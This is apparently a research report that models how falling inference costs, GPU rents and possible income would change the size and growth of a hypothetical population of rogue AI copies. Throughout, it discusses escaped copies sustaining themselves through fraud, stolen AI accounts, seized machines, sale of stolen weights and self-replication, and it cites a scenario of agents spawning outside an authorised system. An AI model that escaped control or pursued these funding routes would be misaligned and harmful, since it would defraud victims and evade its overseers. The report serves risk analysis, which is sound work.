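Some of the less direct evidence points to a similar rate. For open-weight models, the same study found yearly falls of 4.6-fold on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Epoch AI's rate for two-year-old levels of ability is also just under 5-fold a year, and the FrontierMath comparison gives about 5-fold. Epoch's very rough estimate of the overall trend is 5- to 10-fold. Each of these figures has wide uncertainty, so it is partly luck that several are close to 5.

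For the price of agent work at a fixed level of ability, a yearly fall of 2- to 10-fold seems a reasonable range, with about 5-fold as the best single guess. The low end allows for old or modest abilities, whose prices have fallen slowly, and for the chance that token use or failed attempts offset part of the saving. The price of newly available abilities could fall more than 10-fold a year for a while. At 5-fold, $1 million a year would support about 570 copies after one year instead of 114, if every other expense fell at the same rate and the copies moved to cheaper models as they came out.

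## How much cheaper does the same model get?

The estimate of a 5-fold yearly fall applies to copies that keep moving to newer and cheaper models. Copies that keep the same weights pay the price of running those weights, called the same-model price. A rogue population might have to keep the same weights because it depends on one stolen model or because nobody has released a better one.

The cost of a token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, which are the ones that take part in producing it. If a developer trains a new model that matches an old one with half as many active parameters, each token costs roughly half as much. The old model stays the same size, so its price can fall only if the serving software improves, chips do more computation per dollar, or the companies that sell access accept lower profits.

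### Splitting the price decline by cause

Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out how much each cause contributed. They started with the yearly fall in the price of reaching a given test score, then removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

The researchers repeated the estimate with only open-weight models to remove the effect of competition. Any company can host an open-weight model, so a host that charged much more than its costs would lose customers to a cheaper one. Shrinking profit margins should therefore explain little of the decline in these prices. To remove the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers assumed that the hardware for a given amount of computing gets 30% cheaper each year and divided the estimate by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

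| Yearly fall in the price of a given score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, after dividing by 1.43 for hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

On this reasoning, competition accounts for a factor of about 1.2 on the science questions and 2.5 on the mathematics. The factor left at the end, about 3 a year, is the researchers' estimate of algorithmic progress.

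The remainder depends somewhat on the hardware figure, which comes from a 2024 Epoch AI note. The note's title describes a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar, which would make the divisor 1.3 and the remainder about 3.5. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a trend to Epoch AI's chip data and does find that the cost of a unit of computing falls 30% a year. It also finds a 41% fall if each chip runs at the lowest numerical precision it supports, which would leave a remainder of about 2.7. These differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The 90% confidence interval for the remainder runs from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME.

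"Algorithmic progress" here includes better training data, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and designs that use only a fraction of the parameters for each token, all of which require a new model. It also includes better serving software, which can make an old model cheaper too. Both kinds of progress lower the price a host can afford to charge, so the method, which uses only prices, cannot separate them.

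An earlier analysis, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues in 2025, compared open-weight models of different ages using only that year's prices, so hosts were running all of them on current chips and presumably with current software. For the same score on a test of general knowledge, the price fell 3- to 4-fold by one method, and about 12-fold by another, for each year later that a model was released. Better software can't easily explain this drop, because hosts could have used it for the old models too. Most of the saving therefore probably came from the models themselves rather than from chips or software, although hosts may have put less effort into tuning software for models that few customers still wanted.

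The 2025 analysis also divided the savings into fewer active parameters and a lower cost per parameter, and found that the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little among the better models. That cost depends on the model's design as well as on software. For example, grouped-query attention lowers it by reducing the memory a conversation takes up, but developers normally build this technique into a model during training.

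### DeepSeek V4's first six weeks

A more direct approach is to run the same weights repeatedly as the software improves. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, does this in a public benchmark called InferenceX. The models it tracks include DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, released on 24 April 2026.

*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that V4's output on Nvidia's B200 chips rose about 1.7-fold by 5 June. Each user got 50 tokens per second on both dates, and the chips and their power supply stayed the same, so the gain came from software. On the newer B300, output tripled in less than a week.

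The largest gain was on AMD's MI355X. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* records a rise from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip within 26 days, or about 110-fold. But the starting point was barely usable, because much of the model was running on slow fallback code and the chip couldn't yet use the compact four-bit format of V4's published weights. Most of the improvement came from fixing these two problems.

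The Nvidia results also include bug fixes. For over a week, V4 produced invalid text under the default settings of one of Nvidia's own serving programs, though it didn't crash immediately. In another program, a one-line fix for a scaling error helped V4 guess upcoming tokens more accurately, so it could produce text faster.

These guesses are part of multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. The most widely quoted figure for V4, a 5-fold increase in output on Nvidia's GB300, compares an April result without multi-token prediction to a June result with it, according to a blog post from PyTorch, an AI programming library. When both dates used the same mode, the gain was 2.1-fold without the technique and 2.6-fold with it. On another Nvidia system, the comparable gain was about 2.9-fold. Nvidia nevertheless advertised a fall in token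 costs to about a fifth (Tarre, 2026, *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold*).

Copies that had been running V4 since April would have benefited from all of these improvements, including the repairs. But the next month would be unlikely to bring gains as large. If output on the B200 kept rising 1.7-fold every six weeks, it would be about 100 times as high after a year, but a chip's memory and arithmetic speeds limit how much output any software can get from it. Software probably makes a new model two or three times cheaper to run in its first months, then improves more slowly.

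It is hard to say how much more slowly, because the record covers only 43 days. As an indirect measure, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, and the computing power of its chips 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work. Some of that gain probably came from chips with faster memory and better connections, so software probably accounts for less than a 1.8-fold gain.

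Newer software does not always make a model cheaper to run. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* described TileRT, a program that speeds up single conversations. It ran the model GLM-5 on a server with eight B200 chips at 340 tokens per second, almost twice the previous record of 181. But the server could handle only one conversation at a time and produced 160 tokens per second per chip, compared with 240 in a conventional setup on GB300s. A rogue population using TileRT would get faster copies but could not afford more of them.

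### Savings from busier chips and slower copies

A population of AI copies can make some large savings with the same weights and chips, but only once. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a cost study which found that a million output tokens can cost anywhere from $0.21 to $15.25 on identical H100s. The cost depends on how much work the chips are given, since an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one.

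A few copies on their own server would probably pay near the top of that range, so the running cost c can depend on the population's size. This dependence is not included in K = R/c.

Running each copy more slowly also saves money, as it did for MiniMax's M2.5, and the saving can be large. In one InferenceX test, lowering the speed for each user from about 260 tokens per second to 25 raised each chip's total output from about 200 to 5,900.

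### What happens to the prices of old models

Copies that buy tokens instead of renting chips gain from better software only if the seller lowers its prices. Developers rarely lower the price of a closed model already on sale, and Gundlach's team found only one such change in their dataset. Latent Space reported price cuts to GPT-5.6 in 2026, but a population of copies could not count on such cuts.

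Several hosts may compete on price for an open-weight model, but Gundlach's team found that the lowest price of some old models rose, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. The team left out these increases because they did not reflect technical progress. They still raise the running cost of copies that cannot change models.

Software engineers lose interest in old models too. By August 2026, SemiAnalysis had dropped GLM-5.1 from its main benchmark because it was a generation behind. A population with its own copy of the weights could keep running an old model after every host had dropped it, and its agents could try to tune the software that runs it. SemiAnalysis notes that coding agents already speed up routine tuning, but new kinds of optimisation still require expert judgement.

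### Moving the same weights to newer chips

The same weights can also run on better hardware. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) puts the performance of a B200 at about 2.3 times that of an H100, and that of a B300 at about 3.8 times. These figures are per chip, so whether switching saves money depends on how much more the newer chip costs.

Even among recent chips, whether a newer one runs the same model for less depends on the workload. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, V4 Pro cost 34% less to run on the B300 than on the B200 when each user received 200 tokens per second, and about the same on a rack of GB300s as on the B200. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* tests a later version of V4 Pro on long agent sessions, which are closer to what rogue copies would do. Those sessions cost 47% more on the B300 than on the B200, and 54% more on the GB300. These comparisons use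 a large cloud company's costs in July 2026, and the B200 might lose its advantage as engineers tune the software for the newer chips.

The difference in rental price between old and new chips also changes with the market. In November 2025, according to the investor Tunguz, a B200 cost only 28 cents an hour more than its predecessor, the H200. By September 2026, a B200 cost about twice as much as an H100 and had 2.3 times the performance, so renters got only about 12% more computing per dollar. The saving would be larger for a model in a four-bit format, which the B200 handles directly and the H100 does not.

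### What it costs to rent a chip

The hardware trend of 30% a year is based on the purchase price of chips. Rental prices also depend on demand from other customers, and rental prices rose in 2026.

No single series of GPU rental prices covers the whole period, and the available ones measure different things. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, and udn's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* quote the data company Silicon Data. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives one-year contract prices from a survey of more than 100 companies in the market. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, quotes the trading platform Ornn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of actual transactions.

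| Date | Rent for one H100, per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Crosley |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Crosley |
| October 2025 | $1.70 (one-year contract) | SemiAnalysis |
| January 2026 | Just under $2 | udn |
| March 2026 | $2.35 (one-year contract) | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | Nearly $3 | udn |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | 정 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 (transactions) | EconoTimes |

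In Silicon Data's figures, the rent fell by about a third after August 2024, then rose almost back to its starting level by August 2026. The drop from September to October in the table may only reflect the change of index. Rents also vary a lot within a month. Ornn's price ranged from the mid-$2s to above $3 in the 30 days before the September figure.

Rents may have risen more for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in late October that, on Ornn's data, rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200. Silicon Data shows a much smaller increase for the B200, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median advertised rent for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, although the providers and chips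 in the sample changed over time. A rogue population whose model was small enough to run on these chips might have escaped the increase.

The choice of supplier matters more than a year of price changes. *AquiLLM* (2026) found H100s at about $2 to $3.50 an hour from a specialist provider in September 2026, and at about $7 from Microsoft and Amazon. *Spotlight* (2026) found that in June, ordinary rental from the largest cloud companies averaged $10.08 an hour, while spot rental, in which the provider can take the machine back at short notice, averaged $2.87. Spot machines would suit rogue copies that could save their work and restart elsewhere. But switching to a cheaper supplier would lower their costs only once.

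### How the memory shortage raised rents

SemiAnalysis attributes part of the 2026 increase to a shortage of memory chips, which every AI server needs in large numbers. In the first quarter, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. This made new installations look less profitable, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled them.

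Demand for AI agents was growing quickly, so more customers were competing for the chips already in service. SemiAnalysis reported that short-term rentals of every type of chip had sold out by early 2026, and that providers could insist on longer contracts and larger advance payments. A rogue population would probably struggle to sign a long contract, so it would compete for whatever short-term capacity became available.

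The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, rose from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000 in 2026. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to remain scarce through 2027. If it does, GPU rents could stay high for some time even as engineers keep improving the software.

### Three cases for the running cost

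The evidence supports rough yearly figures for three kinds of population: one that keeps its weights and chips, one that keeps its weights but moves to the best chips available, and one that moves to the best chips and also replaces its weights with newer ones of equal ability.

A reasonable guess is that software improvements cut the cost of running an established model by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 a year, with 1.3 as a middle value. This is well below V4's gains in its first weeks and also below Epoch AI's figure of 1.8, which includes better chips. It fits the breakdown for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, where the overall factor of 4.6 is roughly 1.43 for hardware times 1.3 for software times 2.5 for new models. If software contributed 1.8, new models would contribute only about the same.

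| What the population changes | Plausible yearly fall in running cost | Single best guess | Copies on $1 million a year, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only (same weights, same chips) | Between a 1.2-fold rise and a 2.1-fold fall | 1.3-fold | 148 |
| Software and chips (same weights, best available chips) | Between a 1.1-fold rise and a 2.5-fold fall | 1.9-fold | 217 |
| Software, chips and weights (newer weights of equal ability) | 2- to 10-fold | 5-fold | 571 |

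All three estimates start from the illustrative 114 copies at $1 an hour and assume that every other expense falls at the same rate. The best guess for unchanged chips also assumes that their rent stays level, while the best guess for the best available chips assumes that rents follow the long-run fall in hardware costs.

The low ends of the first two ranges describe a year like 2026, when the rent for an H100 rose 35%. Even with a 1.3-fold gain from software, a population that kept renting H100s would have shrunk from 114 copies to about 110. Moving to B200s at September's prices would have raised it to about 123. Higher rents also make newer models more expensive to run, which may be one reason Zhu's price index did not fall between January and July 2026.

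If there are no new models, only the two cases with unchanged weights apply. A population that can rent any chips belongs in the case with the best available chips, since better chips are not new models. A population that runs on seized machines is closer to the case with unchanged chips, except that it pays no rent, so rising rents do not affect it. Rounding the weights to a more compact format keeps essentially the same model, but training a smaller model to imitate the old one creates a new model, even if the copies do the training themselves.

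Even if new releases stopped, a population running an inefficient model could switch to the cheapest existing model of equal ability. At the costs per task that Sourati's team found, moving from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Claude Opus 5.5 could more than double the number of copies a budget could sustain. After that switch, the running cost would fall only as fast as software and chips improved.

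## What could the copies earn or steal, and would it last as AI gets cheaper?

Lower running costs support more copies only if the population's total income holds up. The $1 million a year that sustains 114 copies is hypothetical, but real markets give some idea of how hard it would be to obtain. Each copy has to bring in $8,760 a year to cover its running costs, plus its share of the cost of replacing lost copies.

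### How much money is available

Freelance marketplaces are an obvious place for an AI agent to look for lawful work, because clients there hire strangers for short jobs and receive the results online. On Fiverr, one of the larger marketplaces, 3.1 million buyers spent an average of $342 each in 2025, according to CNews' *Генеративный ИИ разорвал фриланс надвое* (2026). That comes to about $1.06 billion. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) quotes a much larger figure from the marketplace Upwork, which says freelancers contribute $1.35 trillion to the United States economy, but that figure covers all freelancing, including work that can't be done through a computer.

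Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to online crime in complaints to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. Many victims never complain to the FBI, and the Consumer Federation of America estimates that the true losses were $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

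The FBI also counted scams involving AI for the first time. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses. As far as anyone knows, people ran these scams, so the figure shows what criminals can take with AI tools, not what an agent could take by itself.

The next table shows how many copies 1% of each total would sustain. The 1% share is only an illustration.

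| Source of money | Yearly total | Copies sustained by 1%, at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reported US losses to AI-related scams | $893 million | 1,019 |
| Spending on Fiverr | $1.06 billion | 1,210 |
| All reported US losses to online crime | $20.9 billion | about 23,800 |
| US losses including unreported ones (estimate) | $148.2 billion | about 169,000 |

A nuisance population of a hundred copies would therefore need only a tiny share of any of these totals.

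Victims usually lose more than criminals keep. Security Point Break (2026) reports that in 3,900 cases of attempted theft worth $1.16 billion, the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million. Reported ransomware losses were only $32.3 million, which the FBI considers too low because many victims leave out the cost of downtime and repairs. Including those costs would give a better estimate of the harm but a worse one of the attackers' takings, because attackers don't receive that money.

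To match takings of $1 million a year by stealing access to AI services, a population would have to use up, for example, 20 accounts a year with $50,000 of unused credit each. Stolen access is hard to compare with the other sources in dollars because the account holder's bill depends on the provider's list prices, which can be well above the cost of the computing.

### What agents can earn from freelance work

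The closest thing to a test of earning power is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built with the testing company Scale Labs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index consists of 240 real projects from Upwork freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took a person a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. Three experts compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's, and the AI passes if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

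When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By late October, the Scale Labs leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%.

If clients paid only for acceptable work, an agent's expected earnings per attempt would be the project's price multiplied by the agent's success rate. The average price was $632.60, but a few large projects raise the average, and the median was $200. The table compares the expected earnings at each price with the most that the researchers let an agent spend on a project.

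| Agent | Projects passed | Expected income per attempt (average project) | Expected income per attempt ($200 project) | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $13 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |

The Center for AI Safety chose limits that most projects would not reach, so the agents usually spent less than the amounts in the last column. But Fable 5 would still have lost money on $200 projects if an attempt cost more than about $32. Opus 5.5, which succeeded more often, would have broken even at about $43. These estimates assume that an agent is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones. That seems reasonable for this test, since the success rate was no lower on projects that took people longer.

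The index combines income and cost in a measure called cost savings, but calculates it from the client's point of view. If the AI fails, the measure records a saving of zero, as though the client had simply hired a person. A rogue copy would still have to pay for the failed attempt.

Failed work would also make it harder for a copy to get more jobs, because clients on Upwork can leave public scores. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work. An AI judge the center built accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges accepted 6.25%. A copy that relied on a similar judge to decide what to deliver would send out mostly unacceptable work.

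The RLI leaves out projects that need conversation with the client, and its agents never have to find work or get paid for it. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore caution that a high score would not mean AI could do a whole job. Epoch AI has also tried newer models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard expected of an employee.

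Evidence of agents earning real money is thinner. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running continuously for a week at $1 an hour costs $168, so the agent would have had about $32 left for everything else. If it earned that much every week, its income of $10,400 a year could support 1.2 copies. But this is one report about one week, and a thousand copies posting on the same websites probably wouldn't earn a thousand times as much.

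Qu's team noted in April 2026 that no comprehensive test measured an agent's revenue and operating costs together. Judging by the RLI figures, leading agents seem close to covering their inference costs on some freelance jobs. If clients kept paying the same prices, a threefold fall in running costs could make many of those jobs profitable.

### Why competition might remove the profit

Competition among copies might lower the prices clients pay. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a future in which people can scan human brains and run them as software. In that future, if a job pays more than it costs to run another copy of a suitable worker, somebody will make another copy and offer to do the job for less. Hanson concluded that wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running a copy.

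Applied to rogue AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Cheaper inference is available to lawful companies and freelancers as well as to rogue copies.
2. Those lawful users can offer clients the same work.
3. They undercut one another until the price of the work is close to the cost of the computing it needs.
4. Rogue copies have to match that price, although they also have expenses that lawful users avoid.

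Cheaper AI can make a rogue copy unprofitable if competition lowers the price of its work while the cost of replacing lost accounts stays the same. Suppose a job takes an hour of running time, which costs $1, and clients pay $1.20 for the job. The copy also spends 10 cents per job replacing accounts it loses, which leaves a profit of 10 cents. If the running cost falls to 33 cents and competition lowers the price to 40 cents, the copy loses about 3 cents on every job.

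But Hanson did not expect low wages to mean few workers. When a service gets cheaper, clients often buy more of it. If the price of a job fell to a third and clients bought twice as many jobs, they would spend a third less in total but need twice as many copies to do the work. Rogue copies could do some of this extra work only if they kept their costs close to those of their lawful competitors.

Rogue copies would find it difficult to earn money competing against companies with far more chips, which can keep their servers busy and run better models. An ability that would be very profitable if nobody else had it may earn almost nothing once every client can buy something better.

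*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, a forum post by Xu based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, gives an example in which a developer starts with between 100 and a million times the resources of a model that has escaped from it. Xu compares the model to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's money doubled relative to the fund's every year, catching up would take 13 years.

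Xu then suggests that the gap may be smaller, because the escaped model carries its own weights, which may be among the developer's most valuable possessions. Xu estimates that if the model cost $1 trillion to train, a competitor might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for it.

Selling model weights would do little to sustain a few hundred rogue copies. Copies that run on an open-weight model could not sell its weights, since anyone can download the same file. The weights of a closed model might fetch a large sum, but only until newer models offered the same ability for less, and the buyer would become another competitor. The copies could still survive without catching up with a leading developer if they found enough work that the developer's customers were not already doing more cheaply.

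### What has happened to freelance work so far

So far, AI has reduced the amount of simple freelance work more clearly than its price. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork has acknowledged AI is hurting contracts worth $500 or less. In a count of 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025, postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Postings for entry-level projects fell another 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

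In many of these cases, clients now use AI to do the work themselves. Someone who would once have paid $50 for a product description can ask a chatbot for one. This may be worse for a rogue copy than a price cut, because there is no job left to bid for.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork workers from 2021 to March 2026. To try to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the market, it compared workers whose work AI could easily do with those whose work it could not. After ChatGPT appeared, workers in the most exposed category won about 7% fewer contracts relative to workers in an unexposed one. In the last year of the study, the difference was 9.6%.

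Clients in the exposed categories also gave less weight to education, experience and past ratings, and moved towards cheaper workers. This fits the premise that AI makes different suppliers' work more alike. The change might even help a rogue copy, which would have no genuine education or job history to show. But workers' advertised hourly rates appear to have stayed fairly stable, so the study does not show prices collapsing towards the cost of computing. The study followed only workers who already had contracts in 2022 and still had a visible profile in 2026, so it leaves out newcomers and anyone who had closed an account.

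Prices have fallen in at least one kind of work. Upwork (2026) reported that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell 13%, which implies that total earnings rose about 65%. It also found that freelancers who did more complex work with AI earned 45% more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects.

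The argument that competition will push prices down therefore looks strongest for the simple work that a rogue copy could do most reliably. Complex projects still pay well, but clients seem to be paying for human judgement about the AI's output. Better agents may be able to supply more of that judgement themselves, and prices for complex work could then fall too.

### Whether crime escapes the competition

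Rogue copies do not have to sell anything, because they could make money through fraud. A fraudster's income depends on how much money the victim has and how much they can be persuaded to send. Lawful companies do not compete for that income by offering lower prices. Rogue copies would also pay no tax, buy no licences and ignore any safety rule that cost a lawful company money or customers.

FBI figures suggest the margin could be large. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives about 453,000 complaints of online fraud for the $17.7 billion in losses, or roughly $39,000 per complaint. That would run a copy at $1 an hour for about four and a half years. The average is somewhat misleading, since a few victims lose enormous sums and the figures leave out the many attempts that fail. Still, the cost of inference probably does little to limit successful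 fraud.

If so, cheaper inference would not by itself reduce income from fraud by much, and the same income would support more copies. But the extra copies would not necessarily bring in more money. If the copies already had enough running time to contact every promising victim, tripling that time would add little.

Defenders of the competition argument can answer that victims are scarce too. A victim can lose the same savings only once, and people may become harder to fool as they receive more fraudulent messages. Human criminals would compete for the same victims. They also get cheaper AI, and they have advantages that a rogue copy lacks, such as being able to pass an identity check or collect cash.

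The number of victims has grown, however. According to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*, the FBI received 288,000 complaints in 2015 and more than a million in 2025. Complaints grew about 13% a year, and the growth began long before criminals had useful language models. Losses grew faster than complaints in 2025.

AI's share of the recent growth in reported losses is unclear. Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025, and victims connected $0.9 billion in losses with AI. Even if all of the AI-related losses were new, they would account for only about a fifth of the rise. Victims may not have noticed AI in other cases, but some of the scams they did connect with AI would probably have happened without it.

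As AI gets cheaper, criminals may be able to steal more in total, but the share that goes to rogue copies may shrink because more people are using the same tools. The published totals don't show which effect would be larger, and the answer could differ between crimes. Extortion, for example, depends partly on finding organisations with weak security, and their defenders can use cheaper AI to fix the weaknesses first.

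### Expressing the disagreement as one number

The dispute is about how much takings change when the running cost changes. If takings vary as a power e of the running cost, then

R = R₀(c/c₀)^e

where R₀ and c₀ are the takings and the running cost at the start. Dividing by c gives the carrying capacity:

K = K₀(c/c₀)^(e − 1)

When e is 0, takings do not depend on the cost of AI, and when e is 1, they fall in proportion to the running cost. The next table starts from the illustrative 114 copies and reduces the running cost to a third.

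| e | Yearly takings after the fall | Copies sustained | Change in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | 342 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | $577,000 | 198 | 1.73 times |
| 1 | $333,000 | 114 | None |
| 1.2 | $268,000 | 92 | 0.80 times |

An e above 1 might describe work that clients start doing themselves, so the copies lose jobs as well as income per job. An e below 0 would mean takings rise as AI gets cheaper, and K would then more than triple. The formula leaves out any extra income from having more copies, including copies funded by reinvesting a surplus.

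Stolen accounts can be at either end of the range. If an account has a spending limit in dollars, a price cut lets the copies run for longer before they reach it, so e is 0. If the limit is in tokens, or the owner notices unusual activity rather than an unusual bill, a price cut doesn't change how long the copies can run. The dollar value of that running time falls with the price, so e is 1.

A population with several sources of income does not have a constant e. Suppose that 70% of the $1 million comes from fraud with an e of 0.2, and 30% from lawful work with an e of 1, so the average e is 0.44. After the running cost falls to a third, fraud brings in about $562,000 and work $100,000, which is enough for about 227 copies. Fraud now provides 85% of the income, so the average e has fallen to about 0.32. If AI kept getting cheaper, the population would depend increasingly on the income source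 that competition reduced least.

### When competitors' costs fall faster

The formula assumes that the copies and their competitors save equally. But on the earlier best guesses, the running cost falls 1.9-fold a year for a population that keeps its old weights and 5-fold for lawful users who move to newer models. If the population's takings follow the lawful users' cost, K changes by a factor of

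1.9 ÷ 5^e

With an e of 0, the population could still grow from 114 copies to 217. It would stay at 114 with an e of about 0.4, and shrink to 97 with an e of 0.5 and to 43 with an e of 1. Cheaper AI could therefore reduce the number of rogue copies even if each copy became cheaper to run.

If developers stopped releasing new models, lawful users would lose most of this advantage. If everyone's costs fell 1.9-fold and e were 0.5, there would be 157 copies after a year. The pause would slow the fall in the copies' running cost, but it would also keep better competitors from reducing the copies' income.

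Nobody has measured e for a rogue population. A plausible range is 0 to 0.5 for fraud, where the running cost seems small compared with the takings, and 0.5 to 1 or more for routine lawful work once agents do most of it. These ranges are guesses, and the second is well above the value implied by current market data. If inference prices fell to a fifth of their level in the year that Upwork's earnings per creative AI contract fell 13%, the contract price varied as only about the 0.09 power of inference cost.

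After a sudden fall in the running cost, the copies' takings might stay almost unchanged for some months, because freelancers' prices still mostly reflect the cost of human time and because clients and competitors need time to respond. K would then rise by nearly as much as the lower running cost allows. The population could later lose part of that gain as lawful users took over the work and other criminals reached the same victims.

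## When does a lower running cost turn a stable population into a growing one?

A rogue population that pays for its own computing will usually grow after the running cost falls, because the same income supports more copies, but this growth may soon stop. Tracking growth lasts only while the running cost keeps falling. In self-sustaining growth, existing copies obtain the resources for new copies faster than the population loses copies, so the population could keep growing even if the price of computing never changed again.

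*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of AI systems that help with AI research. Improvements compound if a quantity called the reproduction number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1, but progress can be fast in either case. Rapid growth in the number of rogue copies would also be ambiguous, because it could come from a price cut or from the copies' own earnings.

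### Carrying capacity and losses

Suppose that a population loses a constant fraction m of its copies each year. The logistic equation becomes

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − mN

and if r is larger than m, the population settles at

N = K(1 − m/r)

With the earlier invented values of r = 0.5 and K = 1,000, and with m = 0.2, the population settles at 600. If the running cost halves while takings stay the same, K doubles and so does the population, to 1,200. In the earlier example, where losses rose with the number of copies, doubling K added only four copies.

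If m is 0.6, the population dies out. Even with unlimited resources, for every 100 copies, 50 new ones would start each year and 60 would be lost. A higher K can slow this decline but cannot reverse it. Cheaper computing could stop the decline only by raising r or lowering m.

Tracking growth can still look like steady exponential growth. If K rose 1.3-fold every year and the copies could multiply fast enough to keep up, the population would eventually grow 1.3-fold a year too. The difference would show in a year like 2026, when chip rents rose, because tracking growth would then slow or reverse.

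A population can also grow because something outside it keeps adding members. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, imagines a company whose coding agents are allowed to copy themselves, and a few of the copies begin spawning outside the authorised system. Each rogue copy leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every rogue lineage dies out. But the total number of rogue copies can still rise without limit if the company's own fleet keeps expanding and producing new ones.

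As an invented example, suppose that each rogue copy leaves an average of half a successor per generation and that ten new rogue copies escape from the fleet each generation. The rogue population settles at 20. If the number of escapes instead grew by 30% each generation, the rogue population would eventually grow at the same rate. Cheaper inference could cause this by encouraging companies to run more agents. The growth would not be self-sustaining, since it would end soon after the escapes stopped.

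### Income and removals in one growth rate

Qu and colleagues treat income that covers costs and copying that outpaces removal as successive stages toward an agent that no longer needs people. They say an agent can begin copying itself once its savings exceed a "replication budget", but they do not work out how income affects the rate of copying.

The first of these conditions may not be enough, because an agent that earns only slightly more than it spends may take years to save for a replacement, and defenders may shut it down first. The online essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* treats that condition as enough, arguing that agents which earn more than they spend can survive, and that agents which can survive can replicate.

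The two conditions fit into one growth rate. Suppose that each copy takes in w a year and costs c a year to run, and that setting up a new copy costs s. If the copies spend their whole surplus on new copies, each one pays for (w − c)/s new copies a year. After losses, the growth rate is

g = (w − c)/s − m

The population grows only if what a copy earns (w) is more than its running cost (c) plus its share of the cost of replacing lost copies (ms).

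The table starts from the illustrative running cost of $8,760 a year, with s = $1,000 and a loss rate of m = 1. At that loss rate, the population loses as many copies in a year as it has running on average, so a typical copy lasts about a year.

| Case | Income per copy | Running cost | Growth rate g | 100 copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $9,000 | $8,760 | −0.76 | 47 |
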